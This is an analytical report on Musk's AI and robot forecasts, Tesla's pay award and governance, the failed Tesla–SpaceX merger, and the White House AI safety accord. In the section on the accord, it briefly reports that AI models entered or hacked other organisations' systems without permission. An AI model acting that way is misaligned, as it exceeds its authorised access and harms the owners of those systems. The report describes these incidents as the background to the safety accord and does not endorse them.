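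People will find it hard to agree on whether the AI Musk predicted has arrived. By late 2026 the best models could outdo leading experts at some kinds of mental work but still made mistakes that a careful assistant would not. People who count the best results could say Musk's date was nearly right, while those who require AI to be better at everything could say that such AI was still years off. Musk has not said which test he would accept.

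Musk's forecasts for xAI are less optimistic than his forecasts for the field. He gave Grok 5 only a one-in-ten chance of being the first AI smarter than any human. SpaceX said in its May filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting other capacity there to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026), so if Anthropic builds that AI first, it may well do so on Musk's computers.

### How xAI and Optimus connect

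In March 2026 Musk wrote, without giving a date, that Tesla would be "one of the companies" to reach AGI, and probably the first to do so in "humanoid/atom-shaping form". Molla notes that Musk had previously made such claims about xAI, and that neither Optimus nor Tesla's driving software showed anything like general intelligence at the time. Six months later, Tesla still had to train Optimus separately for each basic task.

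The claim doesn't specify which of Musk's companies would supply the intelligence. A large language model such as Grok is good at understanding a request and working out the steps, but it usually runs in a data centre and responds too slowly to keep a robot balanced or stop a cup from slipping, so the network on Optimus's own chip has to do that. One natural arrangement would be for Grok to turn "clear the table" into a list of actions and for Tesla's network to carry them out. SpaceX would then be selling Tesla part of the robot's intelligence, and Tesla's profit on each robot would depend on the price SpaceX charged.

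Existing links are more modest. Tesla has offered Grok as a voice assistant in its cars since July 2025, although at first it could not control the car. The two companies share the software projects Macrohard and Groktimus, but neither improves Optimus's hands. Tesla also has a stake in SpaceX, so its shareholders gain a little if Grok or the data centres do well.

The largest joint project is the planned Terafab chip factory in Texas, which Intel has also joined. Johnsen said SpaceX's basic motive was worry about supply, since one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips. SpaceX wants chips for data centres on the ground and in orbit, and Tesla wants them for cars and robots. At one chip per robot, the Optimus lines planned for California and Texas would need 11 million chips a year.

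A new chip factory usually struggles to find enough customers to justify its cost. Johnsen said SpaceX and Tesla will commit to buying everything Terafab makes, which he said removes the demand risk and leaves only the risk to the capital. That commitment shifts the demand risk from the factory to the two buyers. If data centres or robots sell more slowly than Musk expects, SpaceX and Tesla will have to pay for chips they can't use. If both sell well and chips are scarce, Musk, who runs both companies, will have to divide the chips between Tesla's Optimus robots and SpaceX's rental business.

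## Musk's personal stake: pay, shares and a possible merger

Musk would have a personal interest in how he divided those chips. He owns roughly 20 per cent of Tesla and 45 per cent of SpaceX (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*), so a billion dollars of extra value is worth about $200 million to him at Tesla and $450 million at SpaceX. But Tesla has promised him up to 423.7 million more shares if it grows enough over ten years, and delivering a million robots would help him earn some of them.

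### The award Tesla's shareholders approved

In September 2025, Tesla's board granted Musk a performance award, which gives him shares only if the company reaches set targets. Shareholders approved it on 6 November by 1.89 billion votes to 565 million, or 77 per cent, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). The award is divided into 12 equal tranches of about 35.3 million shares. For Musk to earn each tranche, Tesla must reach a new market value milestone and meet one operating target, in any order.

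The first step is a Tesla value of $2 trillion and the last is $8.5 trillion, according to R&D World. In an interview that Tesla filed with the securities regulator, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the steps rise by half a trillion dollars each, except the last two, which rise by a full trillion. Tesla's average value has to reach each step over both six months and 30 days, so a brief jump after a speech would not be enough.

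Four of the operating targets concern products and eight concern profit. The profit measure is adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, the declining value of assets and pay in shares, so spending on robot factories and the cost of Musk's award barely reduce it. Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, calls the goals extraordinary and puts Tesla's starting EBITDA at $13 billion.

| Operating target | What Tesla has to reach | Where it stood |
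|---|---|---|
| Cars delivered | 20 million in all | Just over 8 million in autumn 2025 |
| Full Self-Driving subscriptions | 10 million active | 1.74 million in September 2026 |
| Robots delivered | 1 million | None to outside customers by December 2026 |
| Robotaxis in commercial operation | 1 million | Cybercab rides began in Austin in September 2026 |
| Adjusted EBITDA (eight targets) | $50 billion a year, rising to $400 billion | $13 billion in 2025 |

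The award agreement defines the robot target more broadly than Verdict, which describes it as a million Optimus robots. Any robot or other mobile AI product made by or for Tesla counts, except vehicles. It doesn't have to be humanoid, so a million small wheeled machines might qualify. But the target is for deliveries, so robots that Tesla builds and keeps for training presumably don't count.

A million robots in ten years is also far fewer than the 27 million a year it would take for Optimus alone to justify Tesla's September 2026 share price.

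### One tranche in numbers

Suppose Tesla's value averages $2 trillion and it has delivered its 20 millionth car. With the 3.953 billion shares Tesla had in October 2026, each share would be worth about $506 and a tranche would be worth $17.9 billion. The award deducts $334.09 a share, Tesla's price on the day of the grant, so that Musk profits only from growth since then. He would keep about $172 a share, or $6.1 billion for the tranche.

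Press reports put the full award at up to $1 trillion because it was meant to equal 12 per cent of an $8.5 trillion company. Tesla has issued more shares since then. Based on the October 2026 share count, all 12 tranches would be worth about $910 billion if Tesla reached that valuation, or $770 billion after the deduction.

Asianet Newsable reports that the shares in Musk's award vest between 2033 and 2035, and Verdict adds that he must stay at Tesla until then as chief executive or as the executive in charge of products or operations. If he earned a tranche in 2027 and the price fell below $334 by 2033, the tranche would be worth nothing. Enthusiasm for robots would therefore do little for this award unless it lasted.

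If Tesla misses a target, Musk loses only the tranche that depends on it. If Tesla reached a value of $4 trillion, the fifth step, but met only two operating targets, he would earn two tranches. If it met every target except the one for robots, he would lose one of the twelve tranches. Any tranche he has not earned after ten years lapses.

In an article reproduced in another Tesla filing, Denholm said of Musk, "He gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals." That is nearly right, except that the agreement lets the board treat an operating target as met if an event such as a war, a natural disaster or a change in the law interfered with meeting it.

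### What investors' hopes could earn him

Tesla was worth $1.413 trillion on 28 September 2026, so its shares had to rise by 42 per cent to reach the first market-value step. Investors' expectations directly affect the share price, so greater optimism alone could produce that rise.

Tesla needs customers to meet the operating targets, but it could meet two of them with products it already sells. The car target requires an average of 1.2 million cars a year through 2035, according to the article in Tesla's filing. Tesla delivered almost half a million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At their recent growth rate, Full Self-Driving subscriptions would pass the target of 10 million in early 2030.

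Musk could therefore earn two tranches, worth about $21 billion after the deduction, from cars, software and a market value of $2.5 trillion before any customer had received a robot. The other ten require robots, robotaxis or several times Tesla's present profit. A high share price would help with these too by letting Tesla raise money for factories more cheaply, but customers would still have to buy what the factories made.

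The award mostly rewards Musk for delivering results, as the board says, but his existing shares can gain value without his meeting any target. A 10 per cent rise in Tesla's share price from its September level would add about $28 billion to the value of a 20 per cent stake, more than the first two tranches of the award combined.

Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended rejecting the award because it would dilute other shareholders too much. It also noted that Musk had pledged about 236 million Tesla shares as security for personal loans. Lenders may sell pledged shares if the price falls too far, which Glass Lewis thinks can tempt an executive to push up the price in the short term. That temptation looks weak for Musk, because Tesla caps these loans at $3.5 billion and that many shares were worth $84 billion in September 2026. The price would have to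 collapse before lenders had reason to sell. Glass Lewis also judged that his interests generally matched those of other long-term shareholders.

### Votes and the "robot army"

Musk also wanted voting power at Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, two weeks before the vote on the award, he said he was not comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it. In *Elon Musk Wants $1 Trillion to Build Tesla’s Robot Army*, Alleyne (2025) wrote that Musk wanted to be paid like the general of a robot revolution.

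Musk's threat to build elsewhere was credible because he already owned xAI, which was also competing to develop AI. Verdict reports that he raised the possibility of leaving Tesla during the pay negotiations. In an October 2025 letter to shareholders, Tesla argued that it could not risk losing its best leader while companies were racing to bring new AI to market.

Musk cannot vote the award shares as he likes until he earns them, but each tranche he earns adds to his votes. The full award, on top of what he held in 2025, would give him about the 25 per cent of the votes he asked for. He moved closer to that level in December 2025, when the Delaware Supreme Court restored a separate 2018 pay award that a lower court had cancelled, giving him back options on about 300 million shares.

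It is reasonable to worry about who would control millions of capable robots, and that worry applies to Musk too. He seemed to accept this in 2024, when he said that other shareholders could still overrule him if he had 25 per cent of the votes. Other shareholders can't overrule him at SpaceX, where some shares carry ten votes each and Gerut reports that he controls about 82 per cent of the votes.

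SpaceX has also given him awards, with even more remote targets. One depends on SpaceX reaching a $7.5 trillion valuation and on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Another depends on market value and on data centres in space with 100 terawatts of computing capacity, almost thirty times the world's current electricity use. These awards can hardly affect what he does this year. His existing SpaceX shares give him a much stronger reason to care about demand for AI.

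Forbes estimated Musk's wealth at about $890 billion in early December 2026, nearly all of it in Tesla and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tesla, SpaceX end merger talks over valuation deadlock plunging Tesla shares*. The estimate is lower than the combined market value of a 20 per cent stake in Tesla and a 45 per cent stake in SpaceX, perhaps because those percentages include shares he has yet to earn.

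### Tesla's money in xAI, and the lawsuit

At the November 2025 meeting, Tesla's shareholders also voted on a proposal that the company invest in xAI. The Form 8-K records 1,059 million votes for it, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. Tesla's bylaws generally count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43 per cent support. But the vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI.

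SpaceX bought xAI a few weeks later and paid in its own shares, which gave Tesla a small stake in SpaceX. Even if that stake has doubled in value, it is worth less than 0.3 per cent of Tesla, so it gives Tesla's shareholders almost none of any profit from AI.

The companies also trade with each other. SpaceX bought $405 million of Tesla's large batteries in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Musk has an interest in both sides of such deals, and his percentage stake in SpaceX is more than twice his stake in Tesla.

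In June 2024, three Tesla shareholders sued Musk in Delaware over xAI. The shareholders, a pension fund for bakers and truck drivers in Cleveland and two individual investors, accused him of starting a competitor to Tesla, hiring away its AI engineers and sending chips that Nvidia had reserved for Tesla to xAI instead. They wanted him to hand his xAI stake to Tesla. Musk said that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips at the time.

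The shareholders' best evidence is that Musk has long told investors to think of Tesla as an AI company, and has since given it xAI's old goal of building artificial general intelligence. In his defence, a chatbot is a different product from a car or a robot, and xAI lost billions of dollars that Tesla's shareholders might not have wanted to risk.

New lawsuits of this kind have become much harder to bring. In May 2025 Tesla changed its bylaws, as Texas law allows, so that only shareholders with at least 3 per cent of the company can sue on its behalf. A stake of that size was worth about $42 billion in September 2026. A proposal to repeal the rule got a quarter of the votes in November 2025.

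### The merger talks

A merger would have removed many of these conflicts by giving both companies the same owners. It was still a rumour on the day of the White House briefing, but Tesla was already making it easier to win a close vote. *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reported on 29 September that the securities regulator had cleared a programme that let small shareholders have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends.

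A merger needs the support of more than half of all Tesla shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. Musk's 2025 pay award won 77 per cent of the votes for or against but only about 57 per cent of all shares. At the same turnout, a merger would need about two-thirds of the votes.

Musk disclosed the talks on SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October. He said each company had formed, at the request of shareholders, a special committee of independent directors to consider a merger. He could not take part because he was "a conflicted party", but he still called the merger a good idea. Gerut lists Musk's reasons as shared work on AI software, chip design, robotics and connectivity, along with the planned Terafab chip factory.

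Reuters had reported three possible structures: SpaceX could buy Tesla, a new parent company could own both, or the companies could combine through an exchange of shares. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the companies might announce an agreement in December or early 2027. They had not yet settled how to divide the combined company between their investors or who would govern it. By 30 November, the Wall Street Journal expected an all-stock deal by the end of the year, according to *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026).

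### Why the two share prices mattered

In an all-stock merger, shareholders swap their shares for shares in the combined company instead of receiving cash, and the exchange ratio determines how much of it each group gets. At the last closing prices before the talks ended, Tesla was worth $1.62 trillion and SpaceX $1.79 trillion. A merger at those prices would have given Tesla's owners 47.5 per cent of the new company. If Tesla's shares had first fallen by 10 per cent, they would have received 45 per cent.

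Each group therefore wanted its own shares to be valued highly when the directors agreed on the ratio. Musk belonged to both groups but owned a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. If the directors had moved one per cent of the combined company, worth $34 billion, from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would have lost about $7 billion on his Tesla shares and gained $15 billion on his SpaceX shares. He stood to gain from terms that were bad for Tesla's other shareholders, which is a good reason to have excluded him from the directors' negotiations.

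Predictions about robots tend to make Tesla look more valuable, while predictions about superintelligence do more for SpaceX's perceived value. Anything Musk said on either subject could therefore have shifted the share exchange ratio in a merger of the two companies, even if he didn't intend it to.

The Tesla directors who replaced him also had ties to SpaceX. Ira Ehrenpreis chairs SpaceX's pay and nominating committee, and James Murdoch has invested in the company.

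### Dilution and the case for combining

Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, objects that everyone except Musk would own a smaller share of the combined company. That is true, but a smaller share is not necessarily a loss. At market prices, a fund with 1 per cent of Tesla would have held $16.2 billion of shares before a merger and the same amount afterwards, as 0.475 per cent of a company twice the size. It would have lost money only if the exchange ratio undervalued Tesla.

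The other shareholders' loss of voting power is a more serious objection. Musk would have owned about a third of the combined company, well over the 25 per cent he wanted at Tesla, without delivering a robot. If the new company had kept SpaceX's ten-vote shares, he might have controlled it outright, and Tesla's other shareholders, who can now outvote him, would have permanently lost that power.

Musk's pay award would also have needed changing. A combined company worth $3.4 trillion would have started above the award's first three market-value targets, so Musk would have met them just by merging the companies unless the directors raised them.

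SpaceX's shareholders had the opposite complaint. The research firm New Constructs called a deal "the only way to bail out Tesla shareholders" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"*). On this view, Tesla's shares are overpriced, and SpaceX would be giving up part of a better business to buy them. SpaceX is also expensive, at about 31 times its annualised revenue compared with 14 times for Tesla, but its revenue more than doubled in a year while Tesla's did not grow.

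The best argument for a merger is that robots need both companies' products. While the companies are separate, every deal over Grok or Terafab's chips creates a conflict of interest for Musk and could lead to a lawsuit. A merged company could use the chips wherever they would earn the most. A merger would also protect investors from backing the wrong half of Musk's forecast. But investors can already get that protection by buying shares in both companies, and companies with different owners routinely sell each other chips and software.

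Regulators might also have objected, because Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and SpaceX is a major Pentagon contractor. Tiarsmith says Tesla might have had to sell its Chinese business.

### How the talks ended

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Denholm said the companies had not reached agreement and might never do so. Four days later, both companies called off the talks after failing to agree on price and other terms, according to the filings quoted in ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). SpaceX also dissolved its committee.

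Shawn Campbell, an adviser at Camelthorn Investments, which owns shares in both companies, told Reuters that the merger's failure showed the independent directors were doing their job. He has a point, since the committees turned the merger down even though Musk had publicly backed it.

Tesla's shares fell by more than 10 per cent before the market opened that morning, while SpaceX's rose by about 2 per cent. Investors had apparently expected SpaceX to pay more than the market price for Tesla. Some of Tesla's rise since September had therefore come from hopes of a deal, which makes the rise weak evidence that investors had become more confident in Optimus. At those prices, Musk's Tesla stake lost about $32 billion and his SpaceX stake gained about $16 billion. Tesla was worth roughly $1.46 trillion and would have to rise by 37 per cent to reach the first market-value target in Musk's pay award.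 The award is now his main route to a quarter of Tesla's votes.

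## What Musk's companies stood to gain from White House policy

The federal government can also affect the value of Tesla and SpaceX by regulating AI, making data centres easier to build and taxing imported robots. On 29 September 2026 President Trump chose to let AI companies regulate themselves. SpaceX had more to gain from this than Tesla did, mainly because SpaceX rents computers to other AI companies that new rules might have slowed down.

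### The alarm before the lunch

Trump invited the executives after a series of safety failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

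Voters were also worried about AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good. Five weeks before the midterm elections, communities across the country were also fighting data centres over electricity demand and utility bills.

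Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted slower development and government guardrails. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, however, told the Dreamforce software conference that no new laws were necessary and that companies should run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

Musk's own position is less clear. *Zuckerberg and the boss of Nvidia* (Williams, 2026) places him with Amodei and Altman among those asking for a slowdown. That is a single, brief report, and it doesn't fit easily with Musk's remark in July that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. Still, it would be a mistake to assume he went to Washington to argue for speed.

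### What SpaceX signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of a page of commitments and a page of signatures. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and it has four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
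3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no legal force. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah," according to Roll Call. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the accord mentions no penalties and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

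Musk signed for the xAI business, so the promises apply to SpaceX and not to Tesla. The risks in the first layer come from software. Ordinary safety and liability law would cover an accident in which an Optimus robot injured someone by dropping a heavy box.

The documented benefit to SpaceX is that it faces no new regulatory requirements. It plausibly gained more from the absence of a law limiting Anthropic, though this is an inference. Anthropic supplied about two-thirds of the SpaceX AI segment's third-quarter revenue and can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If a law had stopped Anthropic from training bigger models, Anthropic would have needed fewer computers, and SpaceX could have lost rent even if the law did not apply to Grok.

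However, Trump had already pushed back against calls for new safety rules, so the accord probably preserved SpaceX's position more than it improved it. Under the accord, SpaceX picks and pays its own auditor, which is less of a threat to the company than Musk's earlier proposal that it and rivals such as OpenAI test each other's models before release.

### The deadlines and what they cost

The accord set no dates; those came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording, which is firmer for some steps than for others.

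| Date | Step | White House wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed" to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do it |

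Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. SpaceX could therefore meet every December deadline by signing a contract, forming a new team and publishing a timetable.

The direct cost is small. If SpaceX hired 50 people at $1 million each and paid an auditor $20 million, it would spend $70 million a year. The AI segment spent that much on capital expenditure about every nine and a half hours in the third quarter. A bad audit could cost much more if it delayed a new Grok model or frightened business customers. But SpaceX would decide whether to delay the model, and it might be able to keep the audit private.

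The board committee looks like the weakest layer at SpaceX. Musk controls about 82 per cent of the votes there, so directors who displease him may lose their seats. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta. A committee can't overrule a chief executive who can replace its members, but an independent one can still be useful, since directors have legal duties to all shareholders and a written warning is hard to ignore in a later lawsuit.

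The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. This is a risk for SpaceX, because a promise it can now interpret for itself could become a legal duty enforced by fines. SpaceX could also benefit, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and if Congress later copies those standards, SpaceX will have helped write them. Smaller AI companies that weren't involved would have to follow them too, and would find a 50-person safety team much harder to afford.

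### Support for data centres

Trump restated his support for building data centres quickly. He said the only reason for a community to oppose one was that it wanted to "end up being backwards and poor". Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson discussed the expansion with the executives.

This was encouragement, and reports from the time don't connect it to any permit, subsidy or site. State and local governments decide most of what gets built where, so support from a county commission would help SpaceX more around Memphis than support from the president.

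Trump also promised that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", which could become expensive, but he did not name a sum. If SpaceX gave host communities one per cent of what its AI segment spent on data centres and other assets in the third quarter, it would pay about $164 million, or 38 per cent of the segment's operating profit.

Easier building would have a downside for SpaceX even if it cost the company nothing. SpaceX can charge high rents because AI developers are short of computing power. If every data-centre owner can build quickly, SpaceX gets more capacity to rent out, but it also faces more competitors, and the shortage ends sooner. Local resistance protects existing data centres from new competition and strengthens the case for putting new ones in orbit, where SpaceX would have an obvious advantage.

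More data centres should bring Tesla more customers for its large batteries, sales of which had fallen in the third quarter. SpaceX is already a customer. Battery sales are a more immediate link between White House policy and Tesla's revenue than anything involving Optimus.

### The new name

The executive order on "Super Intelligence" directed federal agencies to use the term in official correspondence, websites and reports. It describes AI's improving abilities as "a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump, who had earlier complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

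SpaceX gained no money or legal rights from the order. At most it gained some publicity, because an investor who sees "Super Intelligence" in SpaceX's accounts could think Grok is closer to the machines in Musk's forecast than it is. But Google and OpenAI can also use the label, so it gives SpaceX no advantage over them.

### Robots and the Chinese competition

The Straits Times did not mention humanoid robots in its account of the day's announcements. Tesla still has a clear interest in federal robot policy, because Chinese companies sell most of the world's humanoids. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. Earlier investigations under the same law led to tariffs on steel and cars.

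A tariff on finished robots could help Tesla considerably at home. A 50 per cent tariff would raise the price of a $20,000 Chinese humanoid to $30,000, which is what Musk guessed an Optimus might cost. A tariff on parts would hurt Tesla, because it has been working with suppliers in Taiwan on the robot's joints and gears. China could also retaliate against Tesla's factory in Shanghai. Until Tesla has a robot to sell, which it expects in late 2027, a tariff on finished robots would mostly raise prices for American companies that want robots now.

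### What Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei said

Musk was one of several executives on the driveway whose companies would profit from optimism about AI. Another was Huang, who credited the building boom with a million American jobs and whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly all of the others. At the White House he said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Nvidia gains from every new data centre, whoever owns it, and from public trust that keeps people willing to accept them.

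Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to "robust internal controls". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he drafted the document himself, which would give him good reason to defend it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

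Amodei was the most guarded of the three. He said that if the companies got this right and worked with Trump and one another, "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine, and he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He spoke for 36 seconds, compared with Musk's 94. Anthropic also had a great deal at stake, since its leaked draft prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei had still asked for rules that would bind Anthropic, which is some evidence that he believes his warnings, although they would also hold back his competitors.

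In the reported quotations, only Musk promised the public a particular kind of life. The others spoke of trust, controls, jobs and winning. At the Saudi investment forum in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would become optional, while Huang said only that "everybody's jobs will be different", according to Fortune (2025). Ten months later, when a reporter asked about people without jobs, Musk's answer was closer to Huang's usual position than to his own.

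### How a forecast of plenty answers the fears

A prediction of abundance gives worried voters a reason to put up with AI. People who expect to lose their jobs hear that they will have a high income anyway, and people who dislike a nearby data centre hear that it will help produce better medicine than billionaires get today. If that medicine is coming, more people will die for each year it is delayed, which makes a slowdown look cruel.

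Trump had used the same approach within the first few minutes of the session. When a reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, he replied that a good actor could do tremendous things in medicine. Neither his reply nor Musk's forecast answers a question about hacking, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous even if another model is curing cancer.

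Even if Musk's forecast is accepted, it does not clearly favour speed. He has put the chance of a very good future at about 80 per cent or higher. If that future would last 100 years without a pause and 99 years with a one-year pause, an 80 per cent chance gives 80 expected good years without the pause. The pause would match that if it raised the chance of success to about 81 per cent. If the extra time for safety work raised the chance by two percentage points, someone who fully believed in abundance should want the pause.

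The calculation leaves out the people who would die during that year and never see the benefits, and it assumes that a pause would make AI safer. Huang and Trump might also say that China would not pause. These objections are serious, but none of them follows from how wonderful the future will be. The better that future is, the more we lose by delaying it, but the loss from never reaching it grows by much more.

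### Whether Musk's remarks changed any decision

Musk's remarks on the driveway came too late to affect the day's main decisions. Trump and the six executives had already signed the accord, and Trump opened the session by announcing that the new name was official.

Trump's general view of AI was also settled by then. In a call with Huang during the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he said that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world", and The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) describes him as increasingly echoing Huang. *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two days before the lunch he said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'" The vice president likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry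 accord* (Robles, 2026).

Reporting on the origins of these decisions points to other executives. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had at the previous week's state dinner for President Xi. The Wall Street Journal found that Huang led the push for the new name and questioned Amodei about his warnings at the White House, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). None of these accounts credits Musk's forecast with changing a decision.

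Musk had access. He spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, and SpaceX was listed as a sponsor in the programme for that morning's launch of a government AI website. Others had bought access too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Musk may also have made his case for abundance over lunch, which was closed to the press. But access gave him only a chance to influence policy, and on the evidence so far, Zuckerberg and Huang made more use of theirs.

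## What critics and analysts said about the forecasts and the interests

Few people responded to Musk's driveway remarks in print, and most who did were journalists or bloggers. Few if any economists, unions or members of Congress appear to have responded directly. The safety accord and the new name for AI got most of the attention that day, and Musk had been making much the same prediction for years. The sharpest criticism came earlier in 2026, especially after his July interview with The Economist.

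Some critics think the forecast is a sales pitch. Others think Musk invests in robots because he believes in them, or that he is right about the direction but wrong about the dates. These views could all be true, since Musk could sincerely believe a forecast that makes him richer, and it could come true much later than he predicted.

### Responses to the September remarks

Hilotin listed five developments that would have to happen together: much more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, far more automated manufacturing, plentiful energy and computing power, and AI-assisted medicine that is demonstrably better in many areas. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Each would have to be 87 per cent likely for all five to have an even chance. Better AI would help with the other four, so they are not really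 independent and the combined chance is higher. But Musk called abundance the most likely outcome by far, which requires a lot of confidence in every one of them.

Stanciuc compared the promise of superb care for everyone with the care Americans get now. The United States came last among ten wealthy countries in the Commonwealth Fund's latest ranking of health systems, and insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act have lost 3 million members since January, when Congress let subsidies expire. Those members did not leave because of a shortage of doctors or machines, which supports Vinod Khosla's view that politics will decide who gets the abundance.

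Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*, adds that the transition and the fair distribution of the benefits remain uncertain. The article's summary attributes this warning to Musk, but the longest quotations from his driveway remarks do not include it. The blogger Mark instead accused Musk, in the title of a post, of wanting socialism.

These writers mostly asked whether Musk could keep his promise. His motives got more attention in October, after Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science. The Straits Times' *Musk back in the spotlight, but politics dims the awe* (2026) reports that he gave at least $276 million to Republican campaigns and suggests that the donations may be an investment to protect SpaceX's and Tesla's ties to the federal government. They may also reflect his politics, since people without government contracts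 donate to campaigns too.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff had made a more detailed case a year earlier in *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025). They wrote that Musk's companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement before Trump took office, and that many of those cases later stalled or ended. Warren, a Democrat, is a political opponent, but her staff listed specific cases that others can check and conceded that not every action on the list broke the law.

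The sum is small compared with what Musk stands to gain from investors' expectations. On the earlier assumptions about Tesla's valuation, the company would gain about $26 billion, eleven times as much, if investors raised their estimate of the robots' chance of success by one percentage point. For anyone worried about Musk's interests, his forecasts therefore deserve at least as much attention as his government contracts.

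### The charge that the forecast is a sales pitch

Lance Ulanoff made this charge most bluntly in a July TechRadar article, *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*. He wrote that the more people believe in AI and robotics, the more money Musk will make, and called him a charlatan "who tells the best story to serve his own ends".

Ulanoff is right that Musk gains from the belief, but that doesn't show whether the robots will work. Ulanoff's doubts about the robots rest on physical limits. AI uses a great deal of electricity and water, and a robot that struggles to empty a dishwasher is a long way from mining and sorting metals. These are good reasons to doubt that it will happen by 2036 but weaker reasons to doubt that it will ever happen, and Ulanoff admits that robots might one day do such work. He still insists that AI won't lift people out of poverty, a prediction about as confident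 as Musk's and no easier to check. He also asked Google's Gemini, which agreed with him, but chatbots often agree with the person asking.

In February, Haye Kesteloo, who edits a site about electric vehicles, wrote in EVXL's *Elon Musk’s “Sustainable Abundance” Vision Promises a World Without Work* that sustainable abundance was partly "a valuation argument dressed in philosophical clothing". He pointed out that the vision had no delivery date and no figures for what each robot would cost and earn, whereas Musk's 2016 plan for Tesla had named vehicle types and set production targets.

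Musk has since given a date for the "age of abundance", 2036, but still no way to measure it, so people could argue for years about whether it had begun. A forecast that the poorest tenth of American households would have a real income of $100,000 by 2036, for example, would be much easier to prove wrong.

Kesteloo also predicted that Tesla would publish the number of Optimus robots in commercial use by the fourth quarter of 2026, and that if it was below 10,000, Musk would change his story again. By early December Tesla had published no such number, and no outside customer had received a robot. Musk had shifted his story a little, from selling robots to the public towards using them for factory jobs, but he had not changed his forecast of abundance. Sina's *马斯克再画饼！比起末日 AI、机器人更可能带来全民高收入* (2026) reports that he repeated the forecast to Tesla's shareholders on 3 December. The title uses a Chinese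 idiom, "drawing a cake", which means making empty promises.

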